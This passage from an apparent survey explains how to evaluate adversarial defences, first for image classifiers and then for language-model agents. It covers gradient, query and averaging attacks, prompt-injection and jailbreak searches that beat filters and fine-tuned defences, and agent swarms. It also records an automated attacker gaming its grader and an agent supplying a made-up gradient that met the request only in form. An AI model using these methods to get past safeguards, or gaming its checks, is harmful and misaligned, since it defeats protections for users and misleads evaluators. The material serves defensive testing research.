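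Targeting one wrong class at a time can also strengthen an attack. On another CIFAR-10 model, an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, reduced accuracy to 48.4%, while nine attacks that each targeted a different wrong label together reduced it to 35.9%. On MNIST the untargeted attack usually did better, so it's worth trying both.

### Projected gradient descent

With a loss $L$ that the attacker wants to raise, such as $-m$, the standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is a little confusing, because the attacker climbs the loss.) If each pixel value may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the rule is

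$$x_{k+1} = \text{Proj}_B\big(x_k + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\big).$$

The search starts at a random point in the perturbation set $B$. At each step it moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then moves any value that has passed the limit back to the limit. Minimax training includes the same procedure, but here the model stays fixed.

On the three-weight classifier, with shifts of up to 0.2 and $\alpha = 0.05$, PGD started from the original input lowers the score from 0.8 to −0.1 in four steps, passing through 0.575, 0.35 and 0.125. Further steps change nothing because every feature has reached its limit.

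### Getting a gradient through a rounding step

Suppose the classifier now has a step in front of it that rounds each feature to the nearest multiple of 0.05. Rounding leaves the original input (0.3, 0.1, 0) unchanged, so its score is still 0.8. Changing any feature by 0.01 doesn't affect the score either, because the rounding undoes the change. The slope of the rounding step is zero here, and by the chain rule so is the gradient of the whole function. PGD started from this input therefore stays there however many steps it takes, and a careless tester would report that the classifier is robust.

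The remedy is to ignore the rounding step only when computing the gradient. The gradient of the score is then the weights, (3, −1, 0.5), and shifting each feature by 0.2 against the sign of its weight gives the same input as before, (0.1, 0.3, −0.2). These values are all multiples of 0.05, so rounding leaves them unchanged. The score falls from 0.8 to −0.1 and the answer flips, as it did without the defence. Rounding also makes this input slightly easier to attack. It takes a shift of about 0.178 to change the plain classifier's answer, but a little over 0.175 is enough with rounding, because the rounding step increases the shift to 0.2.

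If the steps are too small, the attack can stop too early. With steps of 0.02, the first step reaches (0.28, 0.12, −0.02), which rounds back to the original input, so the score doesn't change. An attack that stops at the first step without improvement would stop here. The second step reaches (0.26, 0.14, −0.04), which rounds to (0.25, 0.15, −0.05), and the score drops to 0.575.

Athalye and colleagues named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. If $g$ is a preprocessor whose output stays close to its input, the rule is

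$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker runs the real preprocessor on the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and treats it as the gradient at $\hat{x}$. If a step changes its input more drastically, the attacker needs a smooth function that resembles the step, and uses that function's gradient instead. The smooth function should replace the real step only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in the forward pass as well made the attack useless against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

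They used the identity approximation to beat two real preprocessors, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which applies the example's rounding step to pixels. The method still works on new targets. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested clean-up steps for AI agents that view web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who didn't know about the compression and 8.3% once they attacked through it. The test used only 60 pages, so the second figure could plausibly be from about 2% to 17%, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

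BPDA doesn't suit every preprocessor. Some run a long optimisation on each image, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. For these, Athalye and colleagues suggest searching only among images that the preprocessor $g$ would leave unchanged. The attacker finds a smooth function $h$ with $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, then searches over $z$. This avoids differentiating through $g$, provided the real preprocessor behaves like the ideal one. Defense-GAN's did not, so the attack on it only partly succeeded.

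### Attacking with queries

An attacker can also ignore the model's internals and learn from its answers. If the model gives scores, comparing the scores at two nearby points gives an estimate of the slope between them:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{s(x + h e_i) - s(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ means "change feature $i$ only". In the rounding example, $h = 0.01$ gives zero for every feature. With $h = 0.05$, the estimate is 3 for the first feature, −1 for the second and 0.5 for the third, so six queries recover all the weights. The distance between the two points has to be large enough to cross the steps of the staircase. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and would need 6,144 queries for a single gradient, so practical attacks usually change many values at once in random directions.

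Some models return only a label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that this is enough. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and brings it gradually closer to the original image $o$. From the current image $\tilde{x}_{k-1}$ it proposes a random change $\eta_k$, and the update is

$$\tilde{x}_k = \begin{cases} \tilde{x}_{k-1} + \eta_k & \text{if the model still gets it wrong,} \\ \tilde{x}_{k-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

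Each proposal combines a sideways move, which keeps the distance to $o$ the same, with a small move towards $o$. The attack tunes its own step sizes. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves keep the label wrong, the boundary is too curved for steps of that length, so the attack shortens them.

On undefended networks, this attack found changes about as small as those found by the best gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, its median squared change per pixel value was $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$, against $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$ and $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ for two strong gradient attacks. On MNIST and ImageNet it came second or close to second. However, it needs a large number of queries. Carlini and colleagues say in their 2019 guidelines that it is not unusual for black-box attacks to need more than 100,000.

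*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses the labels more efficiently. From a point $x_t$ on the decision boundary, it tests random nearby points and estimates which way the wrong-label region lies:

$$\hat{g} \propto \sum_b \phi(x_t + r u_b)\, u_b,$$

where the $u_b$ are random directions, $r$ is a small radius, and $\phi$ is +1 if the model gets the point wrong and −1 if it gets it right. It then takes a step

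$$\tilde{x}_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\lVert x_t - o \rVert}{\sqrt{t}}\, \hat{g},$$

with $\hat{g}$ scaled to length 1, shortening the step if it lands on the wrong side. A binary search back towards the original image finds the boundary again, and the cycle repeats. Its designers tried it on defensive distillation and on input binarisation, which is rounding taken to the extreme, and recommend it as a first test for new defences.

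Label-only attacks are hard to block by accident, because a defence that hides its gradients and scores still has to output a label. Randomness is the main exception, because the binary search for the decision boundary goes wrong if labels near it change from one query to the next. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the method to randomised classifiers.

### Averaging over randomness

A randomised defence's gradient varies from run to run. Suppose the three-weight classifier deletes each feature with probability ½ before classifying. On average, one run in eight deletes all three features and gives a gradient of zero. The average gradient over all runs is (1.5, −0.5, 0.25), which is half the original weights with the same signs, so an attacker who averages over enough runs can ignore the defence. With ten runs, the chance that a particular feature was deleted every time is about one in a thousand.

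The general method is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. If $L(x, r)$ is the attacker's loss when the defence makes the random choices $r$, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are separate draws of those choices, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L(x, r)] \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x L(x, r_n)}{n}.$$

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws $n$ fresh sets of random choices at each step and averages the gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws were enough against the defence that randomly switches off neurons. Its designers had tested it only with a single step along the gradient from one draw. EOT combines easily with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and an attacker needs both against a defence that is random and non-differentiable, such as one that patches an image together from pieces of clean ones.

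Averaging with EOT does not fix an attack that uses the wrong loss. In its original evaluation, the noise-based detector described earlier still caught most of the images produced by PGD combined with EOT. Tramèr and colleagues' logit-matching attack cut detection to 17% for the version with one noise source, before they added EOT.

Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the defence's random choices, so that it behaves the same way each time, and attacking that fixed version. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it, probably a bug in the attack. Once the attack works, the tester can turn the randomness back on a little at a time and watch the success rate fall.

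It also helps to classify the same clean image repeatedly, because an evaluator may otherwise mistake noise in the defence for a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence mislabelled clean images 5–10% of the time. Trying a few thousand random changes brought its MNIST accuracy below 50%, but mostly because the defence's estimates were so noisy. Drawing more samples per answer would have fixed that but slowed the defence.

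### Steps and restarts

An attack can fail because it stops too soon, as the designers' attack on Ensemble Diversity did. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. For CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with changes of up to 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defence needed a million. They also recommend using at least ten random starting points, which can reduce the change needed to fool a model by about 10%.

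The best step size differs between models, and Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts it automatically. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and checks its progress at preset iterations. It halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then.

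Their results suggest that effort is better spent on the loss than on the step rule. Averaged over 43 models, the best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.8% accuracy with cross-entropy. Using Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered this by 0.8 points to 54.0%, and switching to the rescaled loss lowered it by another 5.5 points to 48.5%. These are averages, and on a particular defence either change could matter far more. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness tests as particularly sensitive to how testers configure and implement the attack.

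### Signs that the attack has failed

When an attack fails, the evaluator has to work out whether the defence is good or the attack is bad. Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if the attack works properly. Athalye and colleagues list several such results, and Carlini and colleagues add more.

| Warning sign | Why it points to a bad attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | An iterative attack could have taken the same step and then improved on it |
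| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success | The attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else |
| A much larger limit brings no more success | Every change allowed under the old limit is still allowed |
| Random sampling finds fooling inputs that the gradient attack missed | The gradient ought to be a better guide than chance |

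The plain gradient attack on the rounded classifier shows several of these. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 2 doesn't help, nor does removing the limit. Random shifts of up to 0.2 produce a "no" about once in 195 tries, counting a score of exactly zero as "no". A tester who tried a thousand random shifts would almost certainly notice that something was wrong.

Extra steps that bring no improvement are harder to interpret. The search may have found the best attack it can, which is what the doubling test is meant to check, or it may never have moved. The attack on the rounded classifier never moves, yet it passes the doubling test because its result is the same after ten steps as after ten thousand. A plot of the loss at each step can distinguish the two cases. The loss rises and then levels off if the search is working, but is flat from the start or jumps about without any trend if it is stuck.

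Reviewers can miss even glaring signs that an attack is broken. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini demonstrated a defence from a leading security conference. Its accuracy was 92% on clean images and rose to 100% under its designers' own attack, which was run on a subset of the test images. Carlini reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction made the model more accurate, following it in the other should make it less accurate. He changed one character to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

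When a white-box attack does worse than a black-box one, Carlini and colleagues recommend looking at the individual images where only the black-box attack succeeds and asking why following the gradient failed on them. They also suggest running any new attack on an undefended model, or on one built to be weak, because it's easy to write an attack that could never break anything. Their full checklist is much longer, and they warn against following it mechanically because a useless defence could pass every item.

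Finally, the evaluator should save the altered images, reload them, and run them through the real defence with every approximation removed. The evaluator should also check at this stage that no change exceeds the limit. This check would have caught the bug in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere".

### Scoring each input by its worst attack

By this stage the evaluator has usually run several attacks, and the obvious summary is the accuracy under the strongest of them. That is too generous to the defence, since a real attacker, as noted earlier, can pick the attack to suit each image. In this invented test, three attacks each try to fool the model on the same five images:

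| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | 60% |
| Attack on a chosen class | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 60% |
| Query attack | wrong | right | right | right | right | 80% |
| Worst case for each image | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 20% |

No single attack gets accuracy below 60%, but only image 5 survives all three. The weakest attack matters here, because it is the only one that fools the model on image 1. If $a(x)$ is the image that attack $a$ makes from $x$, and $c$ is 1 when the model gets it right and 0 otherwise, the figure to report is

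$$\operatorname*{mean}_x \, \min_a \, c(a(x)), \quad \text{and not} \quad \min_a \, \operatorname*{mean}_x \, c(a(x)).$$

Accuracy against all the attacks together can never be higher than accuracy against the best single attack. In practice the gap is usually much smaller than in the table, because strong attacks tend to succeed on the same images. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on each of 49 models without randomness. One of the larger gaps was on a model where the best single attack left 20.4% accuracy and the four together left 18.5%. On randomised defences the gap reached nearly four points. Since the combined figure takes little extra computation and brings the estimate closer to the truth, there is little reason to leave it out.

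Over many attempts, a randomised defence will sometimes fail by chance, even if none of the attacks has any effect. Picking the worst result for each image would count these chance failures as successful attacks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* avoids this by choosing the altered image first and then scoring it on fresh random draws. If the threat model allows repeated attempts, though, chance failures do count as successes.

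### How much of this a program can do

Croce and Hein thought guidelines were not enough, because even papers that tried to follow them could end up with poor tests. To avoid the need for tuning, they built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every model. The first two use Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, is a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the model's scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

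AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of the 49 models. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the model's designers had used an attack with 180 restarts, which took far more computation. This was strong evidence that many published figures were wrong simply because the attacks had been poorly tuned. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, still uses AutoAttack as its standard tool.

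In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. This is largely compatible with AutoAttack, which automates only the tuning and the choice among a few good losses. A person still has to notice that a preprocessor is piecewise constant, or that a detector needs its own term in the loss. On the rounded classifier, AutoAttack's three gradient attacks would make no progress, and only Square Attack could succeed. Croce and Hein had to modify AutoAttack for randomised defences by averaging gradients over 20 runs and leaving out FAB. They offer it as a minimal test, and it can greatly overestimate robustness. The defence that kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack kept only 11.3% under a tailored attack.

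An AI agent that reads the code and writes its own attack could, in principle, do the part that AutoAttack leaves out. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues, tests this on 51 implementations of published image defences. Its agent works through four tasks in order: run the defence, make it differentiable, take one gradient step, then extend this to a full iterative attack. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was on clean images. For the best model in the first version of the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the numbers that got through each stage were:

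| Stage | Defences remaining, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Running the defence | 31 |
| Making it differentiable | 22 |
| One gradient step | 13 |
| Full iterative attack | 11 |

In half of the 40 failures, the agent never got a working copy of the defence to attack. Old software was a major obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library. People have similar trouble, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the defences they studied than testing them. The other failures had more to do with the agent's understanding. In one case, it gave a non-differentiable step a made-up gradient that added up the pixels, which met the request for a gradient but was unrelated to fooling the classifier. Other attacks stalled on masked gradients, which the agent never worked out how to fix.

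The agents did much better on tidy code. According to the later version by Carlini and colleagues, the combination of agents that broke 37% of the real defences broke 87% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 scored 75% and 79% on the exercises, but 13% and 30% on real code. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in coping with messy software. These models are now at least a year and a half old, and today's agents would probably break more. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also improved on published attacks for language models, mostly by recombining existing ideas.

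The claim that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" is therefore too strong for AI agents, which have broken more than a third of these defences without human help, though it still holds for any fixed package of attacks. An agent's success is stronger evidence than its failure, because anyone can check a set of altered images in minutes, at least when the defence has no randomness. An agent that reports no successful attack may never have got the defence to run, so an evaluator should find out which stage it reached before counting the failure in the defence's favour.

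## Testing the defences of language models

Language models lack most of the features that make image classifiers easy to test. For an image, the perturbation set keeps the attacker close to the original, because a classifier should change its answer when a photo of a cat is swapped for a photo of a dog. A language model that explains how to build a bomb has failed whatever the user typed, so there is no original to stay close to. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything, which leaves them no shared limit for comparing defences. Success is also harder to define than it is for a wrong label, because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

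Attacks on language models are also harder to search for, because text is made of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An attacker therefore can't change a sentence by a tiny amount, as they can with a pixel. The best-known gradient attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to guess which token swaps might help, then tries them out. Nasr and colleagues note that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens.

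*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared GCG, a gradient-based attack, with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a black-box method in which one language model writes candidate attacks and another scores the results. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. In image work, a black-box attack beating a gradient-based one would be a sign that the test may be flawed, but this result is common with language models. Withstanding GCG alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that a defence works.

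Most of the defences in this area target jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model will read for an innocent user, such as an email or a web page. (Some writers call this indirect prompt injection and count jailbreaks as a direct kind.) Injections are most dangerous for agents, which are models that can act through tools, for example by sending email. Refusing is often a good response to a jailbreak, but *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an agent that meets an injection should ignore it and still finish the user's task. Injections are easier to score than jailbreaks, because a program can check whether the agent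 sent the attacker's email. AgentDojo, a popular test environment, runs such checks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked fall into four groups. Three are prompting defences, which add wording or markers to indicate which text the model should trust. Three fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate models that inspect text and block anything suspicious. The last two rely on a secret, such as a hidden test that the model will fail if an injection has diverted it.

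All the attacks follow the same loop: propose some text, score the result, keep the best attempts and adjust. They differ in who or what does the proposing:

- The gradient attack is GCG, which they used on only one defence.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model gets five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and training shifts it towards whatever scored well.
- In the evolutionary search, a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, another model grades them from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries.
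- The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. Only the gradient attack needed white-box access. The reinforcement-learning attack used the model's probabilities. The evolutionary search used the model's replies and, for filters, the filter's confidence score, which many real attackers would not see. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power, as is usual for adaptive attacks.

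Seven of the defences can be added to any model. The table shows how they performed on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
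| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. RPO, a prompting defence against jailbreaks, let through 98% of attacks, and Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks, let through 100%. StruQ, another training defence, failed in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign's designers had reported that injections succeeded about 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search raised that rate to 96%. Attacks also defeated Data Sentinel, which its designers trained with a minimax objective.

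Some of the headline contrasts between static and adaptive attacks need careful reading. Nasr and colleagues report static success rates as low as 1% for the two prompting defences, against more than 95% under adaptive search. The 1% matches their result for Spotlighting on top of Meta-SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B that already resisted the static attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced even the static attack's success, so there was little protection for adaptive search to break. Meta-SecAlign is a better example of a defence that resists static attacks but not adaptive ones. In their tests, the fine-tuning cut static success from 35% to 5% but adaptive success only from 100% to 96%.

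Against the MELON defence, most of the improvement over a static attack came from searching for attacks, and a smaller part came from knowing how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool calls. On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack got past MELON 23% of the time. A search that used no information about MELON raised this to 76%, and a search that used knowledge of how it works raised it to 95%.

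GPT-5 Mini held up better than the other models. The static attack never worked on it, even with no defence, so a 0% static score on this model isn't evidence that a defence works. The search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The 28-point drop with Spotlighting is more than sampling noise would normally produce with 80 scenarios, though the search varies a lot from run to run and was run only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences offer no improvement over the bare model, which seems slightly too strong here. They expect a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test that.

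### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues compared the search with the contest on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. However, a scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it, whereas the search had a single run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

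A year later, automated attacks look stronger. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks from a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this as a sign that human testing is close to saturation. But this figure comes from reusing attacks that people had already written, which is a static evaluation, so it doesn't show that people can no longer write new attacks that work.

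Their own attacker is a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents share notes and a leaderboard, and together can make up to 320 queries to the target per scenario. The tests cover 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to trigger a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging a heart rate during a conversation about tutoring. Using harmless goals tests a model's ability to ignore planted instructions separately from its knowledge of what is dangerous. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt. The Gemini models ran without their external safeguards.

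| Target | Weak attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 queries | Strong attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Strong attacker, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

A tester who used the weak attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score, so a resistance figure means little without the attacking model and its query budget. Resistance also depends on whether the attacker can save strategies that worked in earlier scenarios. When the strong attacker could do this, starting with none stored, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance at 150 queries fell from 35% to 5%.

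The harmless goals probably make the models look more vulnerable than they would in a realistic attack. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a version of their swarm against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its external safeguards switched on, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios where the goals are malicious. It succeeded in six, compared with two for an existing public attack. That run also used a different attacking model and was limited to 25 queries, so it's unclear how much of the lower success rate comes from the goals.

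### Training on yesterday's attacks

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models in those tests, had been attacking its own products for some time. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it did this while developing Gemini 2.5. In a typical scenario, a user asks for a summary of an email, and text planted in the email is meant to make the model send the attacker a passport number from earlier in the conversation. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so the same planted text has to work on 500 conversations that it was not tuned on. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, at a cost of less than $10.

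Shi and colleagues then tried eight defences against each of the three attacks, first with attacks prepared on the undefended model and then with adaptive attacks prepared on the defended one. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the original. In the other eight it did worse, so the search must have failed, because an adaptive attacker could have reused the original text. They suspect something like gradient masking. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and count a success if either works, as with the combined scores for image attacks.

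For Gemini 2.5, the developers fine-tuned the model on thousands of attacks that had worked before. On 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. They then built fresh attacks against the new model:

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
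| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Beam search appends odd-looking tokens to the planted text, and the training nearly stopped it from working. The other two attacks write ordinary sentences and kept much of their effectiveness, especially in the calendar scenario, whose tools the training had not covered. The training lowered attack success by an average of 47 points, but the best attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time in a case where tests with the old attacks had put the rate closer to 18%.

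The best result against TAP in the calendar scenario, 6.2%, came from combining the new model with a simple reminder, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. The reminder would also hinder users who want to share such information, and Shi and colleagues think it probably suits their simple scenarios better than more complex attacks.

He and colleagues found that training a model on attacks can disappoint when the attacks are too similar. They trained Qwen3-4B on attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker that kept producing variations on two successful templates. After this training, 30.7% of attacks from a family the model hadn't seen succeeded, up from 25.7%. Their own defence, RETA, rewards the attacker for variety and trains the model to check that each action follows from the user's request. They report success rates below 10% for each of six adaptive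 attacks. These results are encouraging, but so far they come only from the designers' own tests, as did the claims for the twelve defences above.

They also retested existing defences on small models. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. This change is in the same direction as the earlier results, but part of it may come from the choice of cases, because the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive one from 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

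*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes its defence as an initial step that developers can combine with other defences. The revised paper still reports a 1.9% attack success rate on AgentDojo, and it measures security with static attacks and GCG rather than the kind of search that broke the defence. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only against static injections. Its designers also tried an adaptive attack, but in most cases the attack never scored above zero and so had nothing to improve on. They did not report this as a success for the defence, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

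### An opponent who only chooses what to study

An adaptive opponent can send only ordinary queries. In distillation, someone trains a cheap "student" model on the answers of an expensive "teacher". Companies want to prevent this, and some defences alter the teacher's answers so that they remain useful to readers but teach a student less. Researchers had usually tested these defences with a passive student that gives every answer equal weight.

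Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, let the student choose what to concentrate on. For each question $x$ and answer $y$, the student estimates a value $v(x,y)$, which is how much training on that answer would improve its results on the task it cares about. It then gives the answer a weight

$$w(x,y) \propto e^{\eta\, v(x,y)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how picky the student is, and $\eta = 0$ gives the passive student. They derive this rule as the student's best response in a game where the teacher commits first and the student can only shift its attention so far. In practice it means skipping answers that the defence has filled with repetition and studying the ones that still contain reasoning.

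The paper tests two defences on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Antidistillation sampling steers the teacher away from text that would help a student learn. Product-of-Experts, which the paper proposes, blends the teacher's predictions with those of a small stand-in student. The figures are the student's accuracy after training, so lower is better for the defender.

| Defence | GSM8K, passive | GSM8K, adaptive | MATH, passive | MATH, adaptive |
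|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 57% | 15% | 15% |
| Antidistillation sampling | 34% | 52% | 9% | 13% |
| Product-of-Experts | 39% | 49% | 9% | 13% |

The first row shows that picking out valuable answers doesn't help when there is no defence, so the adaptive student is recovering what the defence was hiding rather than just learning better in general. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling seemed to lower the student's accuracy by 23 points, but the real loss was about five. The teacher also lost five points of accuracy and took nearly three times as long to answer. The MATH results point the same way but are noisier, and the Product-of-Experts gap on MATH is within the range of chance.

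These gaps are lower bounds because the adaptive student only reweighted answers it already had. A real copier could also ask new questions or rewrite the answers.

### When the grader is wrong

All these success rates depend on how success is judged, and for jailbreaks the grader is often another language model. Such graders can overstate how well an attack works. Rando and colleagues note that many of them count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it contains nothing useful. An automated attacker will also exploit the score it is given. While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score without showing anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

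Graders can also miss successful attacks, because text that fools the model may fool the grader into marking a harmful answer as harmless. The problem is worse if a defence uses a filter similar to the grader, because the filter blocks the harmful answers the grader would have caught and lets through the ones the grader misses. If the filter and the grader are the same model, the defence gets a perfect score whether it works or not.

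Checking an agent's actions with ordinary code avoids much of this, but these checks are sometimes wrong too. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with nearly all the right details. In one example, the planted instruction tells the agent to log three numbers. An agent that obeys but gets one number wrong scores 0.82, below the 0.99 threshold, and so counts as having resisted. This strict rule understates how often the agent was hijacked. In the human contest, the automatic check sometimes failed outright, and human judges had to settle appeals.

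A tester can limit errors in the success count by using one score to guide the search and a separate check to count successes, then reading a sample of the results, including attacks marked as failures. Reading only the marked successes would reveal false successes, but not successful attacks that were marked as failures.

### Whether a beatable defence is still useful

Few real attackers can make 800 queries and get a graded score for each one. Even Nasr and colleagues say that filters can be useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Shi and colleagues argue that layers of imperfect defences make attacks take more effort and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect.

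There is some evidence that these defences help. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, both PIGuard and MELON cut the success rate of a well-known static attack from 30% to zero, which is the relevant measure against someone who copies an attack from the internet. PIGuard also raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 46, excluding the 29% of scenarios where the search never succeeded. Fine-tuning had a similar effect, raising the number of queries from 14 for the original Llama model to 37 for Meta-SecAlign.

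The contest offers some further support, but its success rates must partly reflect who took part and what they had already learned. The share of successful submissions rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was added to Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though a filter that only blocks text can't make attacks easier. This makes the fall from 11.1% to 0.4% when MELON was added to one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro less convincing too.

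The defences also make little extra work for attackers, who can easily run 46 queries, and PIGuard nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. A few dozen extra queries would matter more if the operator were watching for repeated attempts, which these tests didn't simulate. Attackers might avoid being watched by practising on another model, but whether that works depends on the target. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, and that TAP succeeded in only about 5% of attempts when it attacked GPT-5 directly. So monitoring could add real protection for a strong model, and a cheap filter that reduces usefulness only slightly is probably worth having too, but neither justifies calling a system robust to a determined attacker.

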